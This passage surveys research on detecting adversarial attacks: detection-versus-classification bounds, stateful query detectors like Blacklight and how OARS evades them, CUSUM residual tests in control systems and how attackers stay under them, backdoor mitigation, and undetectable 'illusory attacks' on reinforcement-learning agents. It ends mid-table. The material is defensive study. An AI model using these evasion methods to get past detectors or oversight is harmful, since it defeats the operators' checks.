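| Ma and colleagues | Digits | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
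| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L-infinity, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

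Miller and colleagues claimed that their detector had a robust accuracy of 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9, equivalent to moving every colour value by about 13 levels out of 255. By the theorem, this would give a classifier with a robust accuracy of 75% at a distance of 1.45, where the best classifier had 30%. Either Miller and colleagues had unknowingly more than doubled the best result in robust classification, or they had not tested their detector against the strongest attacks.

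A third possibility is that slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr admits that this is true for some artificial problems and that nobody knows whether it is true more generally, but he doubts it for photographs. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty is making that robustness generalise to new images. Existing evidence suggests that this takes more data rather than more computation. The slow classifier in the theorem also uses its extra computation only after training, to search around each input.

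The most likely explanation is weak testing. Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, but Tramèr read their results as claims about the worst possible perturbation. The theorem doesn't contradict the weaker claim that a detector catches attackers who are unaware of it.

Raghuram and colleagues claimed that their detector had a robust accuracy of at least 74% on handwritten digits at an L2 distance of 8.9. That accuracy is impossible, because 8.9 is much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to change an image that much could submit a genuine image of another digit.

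Passing the check is not evidence that a detector works. Roth and colleagues' logit test was one of the two detectors that passed, and attackers later evaded it almost every time.

The benchmark also rises as classifiers improve. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives 66.6% as the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity distance of 8/255. This figure cannot replace the 30% in Miller and colleagues' row, because neither perturbation budget contains the other. A limit of 8/255 allows an L2 size of up to 1.74, but only if the change is spread over the whole image. The figure can update the row for Lee and colleagues, whose claim implies 81% robust accuracy at 10/255. The best classifier of 2023 reached only 66.6% against smaller perturbations, so the claim would still have been a remarkable advance two years after Tramèr's paper first appeared.

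By the same check, the reported result for Vashagh and Razavi-Far's 2026 verifier looks believable. On CIFAR-10, the verifier accepted 57% of successful adversarial examples with a budget of 8/255. If the attack nearly always fooled the classifier, the robust accuracy with detection was at most about 43%. The implied classifier would then reach at most about 43% at 4/255, below the 79% that an ordinary robust classifier had scored at that budget five years earlier.

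### Certified detection

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within the budget can succeed on a given input, so later attacks can't reduce its reported accuracy. Tramèr compared a leading certified classifier, by Zhang and colleagues, with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues, both on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity budgets.

| Classifier's budget | Classifier's certified accuracy | Detector's budget | Detector's certified accuracy with detection |
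|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 39% | 8/255 | 37% |
| 8/255 | 33% | 16/255 | 32% |

Applying the converse to the classifier in the first row would give a slow detector with 39% accuracy at 8/255. The real detector reached 37% without an exhaustive search. Tramèr takes this as support for the idea that detectors can handle perturbations about twice as large as classifiers can with current methods.

The match is striking but not very strong evidence, because it rests on two comparisons between the same pair of defences. Chen and colleagues note that the detector adapts existing methods for certified defence, so the two may well share the same weaknesses. Tramèr also says the theorem is less informative here, because computing power clearly helps with certification. Given unlimited time, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every image within the perturbation budget.

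Certification also makes the converse practical, since a detector can reject every input where the proof of the classifier's robustness fails. But the proof can fail even when the classifier is robust on that input, so this detector rejects more normal images than the exhaustive version.

### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem links the difficulty of robust detection to that of robust classification, but it does not prove that robust detection is impossible. It would still hold if both tasks were easy. The KL limit, by contrast, caps what any detector can achieve. Most researchers assume that robust classification is possible because people seem to manage it. If someone builds a much better robust classifier, the converse implies that a much better detector is possible too.

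The proof also relies on a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and some realistic attacks have no such distance. An adversarial patch, such as a sticker, may change the pixels in one small area by any amount, so researchers usually measure it by its area. Suppose one attacker covers a 5-by-5 square (25 pixels) in the top left corner of a 32-by-32 image, and another covers a square of the same size in the bottom right. A single rectangular patch that covers both squares must cover all 1,024 pixels, far more than the 50 in the two squares combined, so the triangle inequality fails.

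The argument can be adapted to patches by counting them instead of measuring them. A detector that withstands any two patches of a given size can be turned into a slow classifier that withstands one, because the classifier's search can undo the attacker's patch by adding another. The argument does not apply to a detector shown to withstand only one patch, which is the usual claim.

The theorem also covers only detectors that evaluate each input separately. It does not apply directly to tests such as USAD, which evaluate a set of inputs together and do not identify which ones to reject.

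### Detection and mitigation

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) studies a similar question without limiting the size of the perturbation. A defender trains a model and gives it to an attacker, who sends back a batch of inputs. In defence by detection, the defender must flag the batch if the model makes more than a few mistakes on it. In defence by mitigation, the defender may also replace the model's answers with better ones, perhaps from a second model that the attacker has never seen. Neither defence may flag ordinary batches often.

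For classification, a detection defence can be turned into a mitigation defence, and vice versa. A detector already counts as a mitigation defence if it returns the model's answers along with its flag. To turn a mitigation defence into a detector, the defender runs it on the batch and flags the batch if its answers differ from the model's on too many inputs. Each input has only one correct label, so the two must disagree wherever the model is wrong and the mitigation defence is right. The error rates get worse by a constant factor.

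This conversion is efficient, which Gluch and Goldwasser present as an advantage over Tramèr's. But it proves a weaker result, because their mitigation defence may still flag a batch instead of answering, so it can meet the definition by flagging every attack. Tramèr's classifier needs the search because it has to give the right answer every time.

The equivalence breaks down for generative models. A request for a poem has many good answers, so two good systems will usually give different ones, and their disagreement does not indicate a mistake. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not. Each input has a difficulty level $k$, and a correct answer is itself an input of difficulty at least $k + \lfloor\sqrt{k}\rfloor$. A model trained on $K$ examples can answer inputs up to about level $K$.

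The attacker starts with an easy input and feeds each of the model's answers back to it as the next, harder input, until the model fails. The attacker then encrypts the input that the model could not answer and submits it. Half of all ordinary inputs are encrypted too, so a detector can't tell this one from the rest.

Mitigation works because the attacker depends on the model for hard inputs, and the model's answers go only slightly beyond level $K$. If $K$ is 10,000, the hardest input the attacker can get is at about level 10,100. The defender can learn to answer it by collecting on the order of 100 new examples, as long as the attacker has far fewer than 10,000 examples of its own.

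The proof assumes that several advanced cryptographic tools exist, including encryption that allows computation on data without decrypting it. The task is highly artificial, and there is no evidence that real text or image generators behave like this. Still, the proof shows that the equivalence for classification cannot hold for every generative task.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem, backdoors, which are hidden triggers that a dishonest trainer plants in a model. For some simple regression tasks, a defender can remove a backdoor's effect without being able to detect it.

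### Guarantees for classifiers that may abstain

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a more encouraging result. A system that may abstain on some inputs is guaranteed to make few mistakes, even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier and can submit any inputs. The system sees the whole batch of test inputs, without their labels, before it decides which ones to reject.

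Their algorithm, Rejectron, starts with a classifier $h$ trained in the usual way, and then repeats these steps:

1. Look for another classifier of the same type that agrees with $h$ on all the training examples but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
2. If the two disagree on only a small share of the batch, stop.
3. Otherwise, reject every input on which they disagree.

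This limits mistakes because the correct labelling rule is a candidate in step 1 if it belongs to the same family of classifiers. If $h$ were still wrong on more than a small share of the batch, the correct rule would disagree with $h$ on those inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

With $n$ training examples and $n$ test inputs, the guarantee is that two rates are both at most

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

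with a probability of at least $1 - p$. One is the share of the batch that the system accepts and mislabels. The other is the share of the original, unaltered test inputs that it would reject. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is: the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way.

With a VC dimension of $d = 10$, 100,000 examples and $p = 1\%$, $r$ is 5.9%. With $d = 1{,}000$ and the same amount of data, $r$ is 59%, which is useless. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions. Even 5.9% allows almost 6,000 wrong answers in a batch of 100,000, so the guarantee does not protect against an attacker who needs only one success. It also sets no limit on how many altered inputs the system rejects, since an attacker could fill the batch with nonsense.

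The guarantee depends on several assumptions besides a low VC dimension. The correct labels must follow the same rule in training and in use, the batch must be available in advance, and the defender must be able to find the best-fitting classifier at every step. The family must also contain a perfect classifier. If its best classifier is wrong 2% of the time, no method can guarantee that both rates stay below 5%.

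Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. It trained a second classifier to tell the training examples from the test batch. Half of the test batch was ordinary. For the other half, an attacker took one misclassified image of each of eight letters and submitted 3,000 copies of it, each with a single pixel changed very slightly. With a suitable threshold, the simplified version had a low error rate and few false alarms. SelectiveNet, a leading method that judges each input by itself, failed on the copies. But thousands of near-identical images are about the easiest attack to detect in a batch.

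Palumbo and colleagues report that the 2020 method performed poorly with deep networks under strong attacks. They limited the attacker to small perturbations and combined access to the batch with the rejection rule from Tramèr's converse. In theory, for data with a given gap between the classes, the combination tolerates perturbations three times as large as access to the batch alone does. However, their learner may not find a model that meets the conditions, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

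A practical version reached 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for ordinary classifiers. Tramèr's theorem does not strictly cover a system that adapts to each batch, but it is still a useful rough check. If a fixed detector achieved this result, the theorem would imply a classifier with 73.9% robust accuracy at 4/255. Classifiers had already reached 79% at that perturbation size by 2021, so the reported result is plausible.

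## Detecting an attack from a series of similar queries

Many models run on a company's servers, where outsiders can only submit inputs and read the outputs. An attacker searching for an adversarial example this way may submit many inputs that differ only slightly. Even if the finished example looks normal, the company can detect the search by recording queries and flagging any that are too similar to earlier ones. Researchers call this stateful detection. Keeping the differences between inputs small helps an attacker evade most other detectors, but it makes the queries easier to flag with this method.

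### Why attackers send near-copies

An attacker who can't see inside a model can't compute a gradient directly, but can estimate one by changing an input slightly and seeing how the output changes. Testing the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image one at a time would take 3,072 queries for a single step. Practical attacks save queries by changing many values at once in random directions. Others start from an image that the model already gives the wrong label and move it towards the original in small steps. In both cases, most queries are near-copies of one another.

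Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found in *Blacklight* that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet were 20 to 380 times closer together in L2 distance than randomly paired photographs.

### Comparing a user's queries with one another

The idea of using query histories to catch attackers in the act of making adversarial examples goes back to Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. Their detector works as follows:

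1. An encoder network turns each query into a list of 256 numbers. Its training teaches it to give similar lists to a picture and to a slightly rotated or brightened copy.
2. The detector finds the 50 most similar lists among the same user's earlier queries and averages their L2 distances from the new one.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the service closes the account.

They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if someone submitted them all in random order.

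Two standard attacks always succeeded, but the detector caught them repeatedly before they did, an average of 288 times for one and 6,377 for the other. That is about one detection every 51 queries, the highest possible rate for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries for comparison.

Chen and colleagues then disguised each query, for example by changing its brightness, before submitting it. The most effective disguise, produced by a trained network, let the attack succeed 76% of the time with an average of 97 detections. An attacker who wanted to keep a single account would have to let the history expire before each detection. If the service stored queries for 100 hours, this would take more than a year. If it stored the last 10,000 queries, the attacker could replace them with random images, which would raise the total cost of each adversarial example from about $20 without the detector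 to about $1,500.

### Matching fingerprints

Blacklight compares each query with those of all users, so opening more accounts doesn't help the attacker. To make this fast, it reduces each image to a short fingerprint. For a CIFAR-10 image, the steps are:

1. Sort each of the 3,072 values into a bin 50 levels wide, so that most small changes disappear.
2. Slide a window of 20 values along the image, one value at a time, which gives 3,053 overlapping windows.
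3. Convert each window into a hash, a number from which nobody can practically recover the original values. A secret random ingredient stops attackers from computing the hashes themselves.
4. Sort the hashes by size and keep the top 50 as the fingerprint.
5. Reject the query if more than 25 of its hashes match those of any stored fingerprint.

Suppose 60 scattered values in a new query fall in different bins from the same values in a stored query. Each value belongs to up to 20 windows, so up to 1,200 hashes change and about 61% stay the same. The fingerprints should then share about 30 of their 50 hashes, and Blacklight rejects the query. If 100 values change bins, only about 34% of the hashes stay the same, so the fingerprints share about 17 and the query gets through. A threshold of 15 would catch it, but in Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 that setting raised the false positive rate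 from 0.0% to 0.74%.

In tests of five attacks on four image datasets, Blacklight detected every attempt, usually within 2 to 7 queries, and none succeeded within 100,000 queries. The lack of successful attempts is slightly less impressive because in 7 of the 20 combinations of attack and dataset, fewer than half of the attempts finished within that limit even without a defence.

Blacklight also flagged at least 96% of the queries in four of the five attacks on CIFAR-10, while Chen and colleagues' detector flagged fewer than 2%. But that detector clears a user's history after each detection, so it can flag at most one query in 51. That rate is enough if losing an account hurts the attacker. Li and colleagues assume it doesn't, so Blacklight rejects queries instead of banning users.

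To save storage, Blacklight deletes its fingerprints periodically, for example once a day. An attacker who waited for the next deletion after every rejection would need about three years to complete the fastest of the five attacks.

### Attacks that learn from refusals

The three-year estimate assumes that the attacker keeps sending the same kind of query. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) showed that attackers can do much better by using refusals to learn how far apart later queries must be to get answers. Their method is called OARS.

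They used it to strengthen six standard attacks and tested them against four stateful defences, including Blacklight and Chen and colleagues' detector. Against Blacklight, the six attacks' success rates rose from 0% to between 81% and 99% on CIFAR-10, and to between 38% and 100% on ImageNet. One attack took about 900 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 model and about 1,540 against Blacklight. The extra queries cost less than a dollar at commercial prices. The largest extra cost was about $18.

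Stricter settings did not help much. When Feng and colleagues changed Blacklight's threshold to the equivalent of 15 matching hashes, the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9% and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. A service could instead give random answers to suspicious queries, so that attackers learn less. But then anyone who submitted the same picture twice might get a wrong label, so an attacker could cause an error without perturbing the picture.

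Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, use a simple model to explain why spacing works. Suppose each query is a single number, and the detector rounds it to the nearest whole number and flags it if the result matches an earlier query. The attacker adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\beta$ to a natural query. Then

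$$\text{detection rate} \le 1 - 2\,\big[1 - \Phi(0.5/\beta)\big]\,(1 - \text{false positive rate}),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard Gaussian distribution below $z$. With a false positive rate of 1%, the detector can catch at most 95% of queries if $\beta$ is 0.25, but only 69% if $\beta$ is 0.5. Accepting a false positive rate of 10% raises the second limit only to 71%. Wider spacing therefore gains the attacker much more than extra false alarms gain the defender. It isn't free, though, because widely spaced queries give a less precise estimate of the gradient.

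### Using the order of the answers

*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes the weakness to comparing queries in pairs. Legitimate queries can be unexpectedly similar, and attackers can adjust theirs to stay just outside the threshold. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) therefore also uses changes in the model's answers over time as evidence of an attack.

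The first phase groups similar queries, using a looser version of Blacklight's matching with secret random rounding. The second phase begins when a group reaches 15 queries. It takes the class that the model predicted for the first query and lists the probability of that class for every query in order. The operator has these probabilities, also known as soft labels, even if users see only the final label. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the probabilities should drift, whereas those for a fixed camera's frames should vary more or less at random.

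The detector checks for drift with the Ljung–Box test, a standard test of whether values in a series depend on earlier ones:

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{r_k^2}{n-k}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of queries, $r_k$ is the correlation between values $k$ places apart, and $h$ is the largest gap tested. With 15 queries and only neighbouring values compared ($h = 1$), a correlation of 0.6 gives $Q = 6.6$. A value at least this high would occur by chance about 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.2 gives $Q = 0.7$, and a value at least that high would occur by chance 39% of the time. Lee and colleagues flag a group if this chance is below 2.5%, so only the first would raise an alarm.

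The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged on ImageNet, out of 100 of each kind. Each sequence had 50 queries. The tuned Blacklight uses the settings that gave it the best overall accuracy.

| Detector | Attacks | Unrelated photographs | Noisy copies of one image | Successive camera stills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default | 100 | 18 | 76 | 96 |
| Blacklight, tuned | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
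| Lee and colleagues | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is a big improvement for anyone who needs to classify video frames. But zero alarms in 100 sequences is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and a busy camera produces thousands of such sequences a day. Some benign sequences also drift. For example, the model's confidence that an object is a car may rise steadily as the car slowly approaches the camera.

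The evidence that the method resists OARS is weaker. Lee and colleagues tested two OARS attacks on 20 images from each dataset, against the first phase alone. To get past it, the attacks had to add about twice as much noise to their queries as they did against Blacklight. For one of them, the standard deviation of the noise rose from 4.0 to 8.1 on CIFAR-10 and from 4.7 to 8.8 on ImageNet, apparently in levels out of 255. Neither attack produced a single adversarial example within 50,000 queries. (The paper's discussion says that OARS does succeed, at the price of heavy noise, but its results show no successes.)

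However, the same two attacks also had a 0% success rate against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported 82% and 98% with only a few thousand queries. Lee and colleagues' version of OARS was probably much weaker, or their test much stricter, so its failure against the new detector is weak evidence that the detector works. The comparison is more informative on ImageNet, where the attacks beat Blacklight 35% and 55% of the time. Nobody has reported a test in which the attacker also tries to hide the drift.

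The detector also needs several queries to identify an attack, an average of 20 on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. In Feng and colleagues' tests, one older attack with slightly rotated, shifted or enlarged queries got past Blacklight on a third of CIFAR-10 images. These successes took an average of two queries, so a detector that waits for 15 similar queries can't stop them.

### Accounts, privacy and storage

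A defender has to decide whose queries to compare. With a separate history for each user, the attacker can spread the search over several accounts. Feng and colleagues needed an average of only 2 to 21 accounts to beat Chen and colleagues' detector, because newer attacks take fewer queries. (The attacks that needed 2 or 3 accepted any wrong label, whereas Chen and colleagues' attacks mostly aimed for a particular one.)

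A shared history closes this gap but creates a privacy problem, as *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out. If the service rejects someone's first submission of a picture, that person can infer that another user has already submitted a very similar one. Storing hashes instead of pictures doesn't prevent this, because the rejection itself reveals the match. This could be a serious leak for a service that analyses medical scans or private photographs.

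Storage is a smaller problem. Li and colleagues estimate that a million fingerprints take up 2 gigabytes, and Chen and colleagues estimate that their longer query history costs at most $0.14 per user per month to store.

An attacker who prepares an adversarial example on a substitute model and submits it once leaves no series of similar queries to detect. Chen and colleagues suggest also training the classifier on adversarial examples made with other models. In their test, this made such attacks much less successful but raised the error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

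### Whether a higher price is enough

Stateful detection may be worthwhile even if determined attackers can beat it, provided that it makes attacks harder. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue that the total number of queries is the wrong measure of this difficulty, because each query that a filter for malware or forbidden images flags as bad may lead to throttling or a suspended account. The classifier itself flags these queries, and it does so because it labels them as bad, not because they resemble earlier ones. They found that existing attacks trigger many such flags, and designed new attacks that trigger 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer.

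That still leaves a few hundred alarms, which *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) considers more than enough to alert a defender. Avoiding alarms can also be expensive. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) reports that the stealthy attacks can make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. At $1.50 per thousand queries, each million costs $1,500.

A refusal is therefore probably more useful to the defender as a warning than as an obstacle. OARS uses refusals to work out how far apart its queries must be, so a service that only refuses queries helps the attacker. If the service also investigates clusters of refusals, it has a chance to intervene, but it must act quickly because some OARS attacks finish within about 200 queries. It would also have to investigate honest users who submit video, since consecutive frames are similar enough to be refused.

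How well this defence deters an attacker also depends on how many adversarial examples they want. If every account requires a verified bank card, having to use up 21 accounts per image might stop someone who wants thousands of images, but it would barely slow down someone who needs only one.

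## Detecting false observations in control systems and autonomous agents

Comparing queries with one another exposes an attacker who sends a series of near-copies. Similarly, a system that controls a power grid, robot or car can check whether each observation fits the earlier ones and the actions it has taken since. For example, a picture of the road 20 metres before a junction and one 60 metres past it may each look normal, but a car can't have taken them a tenth of a second apart, because no car covers 80 metres in that time.

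An attacker who falsifies a machine's observations has to keep them consistent with one another, which matters much more than keeping each one close to the truth.

### Residual tests

Control systems usually contain a model that predicts what each sensor should read next, given the previous state and the latest command. The difference between the reading and the prediction is called the residual. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) treats an attack as a fault that someone has caused, so engineers can also use tests developed for broken sensors to look for attacks.

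The prediction makes these tests much more sensitive than a check on the reading alone. If the water level in a tank can be anywhere from 0 to 200 cm, a reading of 120 cm is never unusual by itself. But if the model can predict the next reading to within 1 cm, a false reading that is off by 10 cm is obvious.

The simplest test raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds a threshold. With several sensors, engineers often use the chi-squared test, which calculates $r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r$ from the list of residuals $r$ and their covariance $\Sigma$ during normal operation. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance again, applied to prediction errors instead of activations.

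### Adding up small deviations

A test that judges each residual separately can miss a long series of small deviations. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) rule, which *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) traces to a 1954 paper by Page, keeps a running total instead. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) uses this version:

$$S_{k+1} = \max(0,\; S_k + r_k - b).$$

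Here $r_k$ is the size of the residual at step $k$, and $b$ is an allowance that keeps the total from growing in normal operation. The total starts at zero. When it crosses a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and resets the total to zero.

Suppose that residuals normally average 0.7, the allowance is 1 and the threshold is 4. An attacker begins to falsify the readings at step 5:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
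|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Running total | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4.2 |

CUSUM raises an alarm at the fifth false reading. A test that compares each residual separately with a threshold of 3 would have missed the attack, because no residual exceeds 2.2. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) cites this sensitivity to small, persistent deviations as the advantage of CUSUM over such single-shot tests. *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025), which applies CUSUM to water networks, tunes CUSUM's allowance and threshold on historical data until the false alarm rate is acceptable.

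An attacker who knows the allowance can keep every residual at 1 or below, so that the total in this example never leaves zero. If the model also bases each prediction on the previous reading, the false readings can drift from the true water level by 1 cm at every step, and be 60 cm out after 60 steps.

A steady upward creep shows up in the signs of the residuals. Random noise normally makes residuals positive about as often as negative, but the creep makes nearly all of them positive, and ten positive residuals in a row happen by chance only once in 1,024 tries. The *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector* checks for such non-random signs. The attacker can respond by mixing large positive residuals with small negative ones, so *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) checks for non-random patterns in both size and sign.

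An attacker can also learn by trial and error how to avoid alarms. In *Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a learned attack on a simulated vehicle's controls pushed the vehicle off course while a chi-squared detector caught only 13 to 15% of attack instances. Even that detection rate could be enough if a single alarm stops the vehicle, because a continuing attack gives the detector many chances to catch it.

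### False readings that agree with one another

Redundant sensors seem to offer a simple defence, since the system can compare their readings. Suppose three sensors measure a quantity whose true value is 10. The system estimates the quantity by averaging the readings, and each sensor's residual is the difference between its reading and this average.

| Sensors raised by 5 | Readings | Estimate | Residuals | L2 size of the change |
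|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| One | 15, 10, 10 | 11.7 | 3.3, −1.7, −1.7 | 5 |
| Two | 15, 15, 10 | 13.3 | 1.7, 1.7, −3.3 | 7.1 |
| All three | 15, 15, 15 | 15 | 0, 0, 0 | 8.7 |

When three sensors measure the same quantity, an attacker leaves no residuals only by shifting all three readings equally, which is also the largest change. If the attacker shifts just two by that amount, the unaltered sensor has the largest residual. An operator who discards the most suspicious reading would then discard the correct one, and the remaining two would agree exactly.

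Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in 2009 that false meter readings can evade detection in electricity grids. A grid operator can't measure everything directly, so software estimates the grid's state from many meters whose readings are linked by the laws of physics. A "bad data" test then rejects readings with large residuals, meaning readings far from the values expected for the estimated state. If the false readings together match a different but possible state, the residuals are no larger than before, and the software accepts the wrong state.

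In *Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid*, Mohammad (2018) explains that the attacker must know how the grid is configured, and describes how false readings could distort electricity prices by changing which lines appear congested. The attacker must also control enough meters. In the three-sensor example, one sensor outside the attacker's control is enough to leave residuals.

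### Illusory attacks

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024) extends the idea from readings at one moment to whole sequences. The victim is a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that has learned by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The adversary changes only what the agent observes. The world still responds to the agent's actions, so the agent may fail without detecting a problem.

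An illusory attack is the solution to this problem:

$$\min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu) \le \kappa.$$

Here $\nu$ is the adversary's rule for choosing false observations, and $R$ is the agent's total reward. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one episode. The agent's trajectories follow the distribution $\rho$ without an attack and $\rho_\nu$ under attack, and $D$ is the KL divergence. (Franzmeyer and colleagues write the limit $\kappa$ as $\epsilon$, but it is not a perturbation budget.) A perfect illusory attack has $\kappa = 0$.

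By Pinsker's inequality, the definition limits how well any detector can tell an attacked episode from a normal one, however many steps the episode has. It does not limit how far an observation may be from the truth. If an adversary repeats the attack over many episodes, the detector gains evidence from each one unless $\kappa$ is zero.

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with a one-step environment with two states. State A occurs a third of the time and state B two thirds. The agent observes the state and picks the matching action. The average rewards in the paper are consistent with a reward of 2 for the right action in A, ½ for the right action in B and 0 for a wrong action.

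| Attack | How often the agent observes A | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1 |
| Unconstrained | 2/3 | 0 |
| Perfect illusory | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The unconstrained adversary always shows the wrong state, so the agent never gets any reward. But the agent observes A twice as often as it would without the attack. A detector that raises an alarm if A appears at least 15 times in 30 episodes would catch this attack 98% of the time, with a false positive rate of 4%.

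The perfect illusory attack always shows B when the state is A. When the state is B, it shows A half the time and B otherwise. The agent then observes A exactly as often as it would without an attack, so it cannot detect the attack over any number of episodes. It picks the right action only when the state is B and it observes B, which happens a third of the time and earns ½, for an average of 1/6. The adversary gives up only a sixth of the damage to be completely undetectable.

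The example relies on the agent being unable to see its true reward while in use. If it could see its reward fall from 1 to 1/6, it would soon know that something was wrong. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume it can't, partly because many real rewards arrive late or rarely.

### Detection rates in four simulations

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested illusory attacks in four standard simulated environments. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it, and in Pendulum it balances a pendulum. In Hopper, it makes a one-legged figure move forward, and in HalfCheetah a two-legged one. The agents observe short lists of numbers, such as positions and speeds, rather than pictures.

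Perfect illusory attacks were possible because the starting positions in these environments are symmetric. If the real pole starts leaning slightly left, the adversary shows the agent a pole leaning equally far right, which is just as likely. From then on, the agent observes a simulation that starts from the false position and responds to its actions, while the real pole falls over.

The team also trained an adversary to reduce the agent's reward while keeping each false observation close to what the dynamics predict. They compared both attacks with SA-MDP, an existing learned attack that aims only to reduce the reward. The two learned attacks had the same perturbation budget of 0.2 per step on scaled observations.

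The detector by Haider and colleagues learns a model of the dynamics from unattacked episodes and gives each step an anomaly score. Franzmeyer and colleagues added a CUSUM rule and set it to flag 3% of unattacked episodes. The table shows the share of attacked episodes it flagged. The damage columns show the reduction in the agent's reward as a share of the reduction under SA-MDP, calculated from the rewards in the paper.

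| Environment | SA-MDP: flagged | Learned illusory: flagged | Learned illusory: damage | Perfect illusory: flagged | Perfect illusory: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 100% | 3.6% | 66% | 3.0% | 85% |
| CartPole | 100% | 3.7% | 99.7% | 3.1% | 96% |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 0% | 67% | 2.9% | 61% |
| Hopper | 96% | 1.6% | 71% | 3.1% | 16% |

The detector flagged illusory attacks about as rarely as normal episodes, and most of these attacks did at least 60% as much damage as SA-MDP attacks. Only the perfect attack on Hopper did less, perhaps because Hopper's foot moves in much the same way whatever the agent observes.

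Making an ordinary attack smaller did much less to hide it, because the smaller perturbations still broke the laws of motion. With the budget cut to 0.05, the detector still flagged SA-MDP in 76 to 100% of episodes. Another attack with this budget was almost harmless, reducing the CartPole score only from 500 to 485, yet the detector flagged it 87% of the time.

The results don't depend on one detector. In an earlier version of the paper, Franzmeyer and colleagues used a much simpler detector, a small network that predicts the next observation. It flags the episode if any prediction is too far off. It caught 94 to 99.7% of ordinary attacks but flagged less than 5% of episodes under the learned illusory attack. At the smaller budget, the simpler detector did better than Haider and colleagues' detector against SA-MDP in three of the four environments.

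The learned attacks seem easier to recognise than the table indicates. The detector flagged none of the attacked HalfCheetah episodes but 3.1% of normal ones. With about 1,000 episodes of each kind, that gap is too large to be chance, so the attacked episodes must look unusually regular. A test that also flagged unusually low anomaly scores might catch some of them. CartPole gives one point for each step the pole stays up, so a score of 11 means the episode ended after 11 steps instead of the usual 500. Anyone recording episode lengths would notice this, but only after the pole had fallen.

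The learned attacks also lack the guarantee in the definition. The KL divergence between whole trajectories is very hard to estimate, so the adversary's training penalised the squared distance between each false observation and the predicted one. Franzmeyer and colleagues controlled the exact divergence only in the two-state environment, which lasts one step. Jain's master's thesis, *Illusory Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), extended the exact method to two steps.

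### Whether people notice

In a study of human detection, ten graduate students who knew nothing about the attacks watched an introductory video of CartPole and Pendulum running normally, then 42 short clips, some attacked and some not. For each clip, they said whether the system was the same as in the introduction. The table shows how often they said it was different.

| Clips | Pendulum | CartPole | Both |
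|---|---|---|---|
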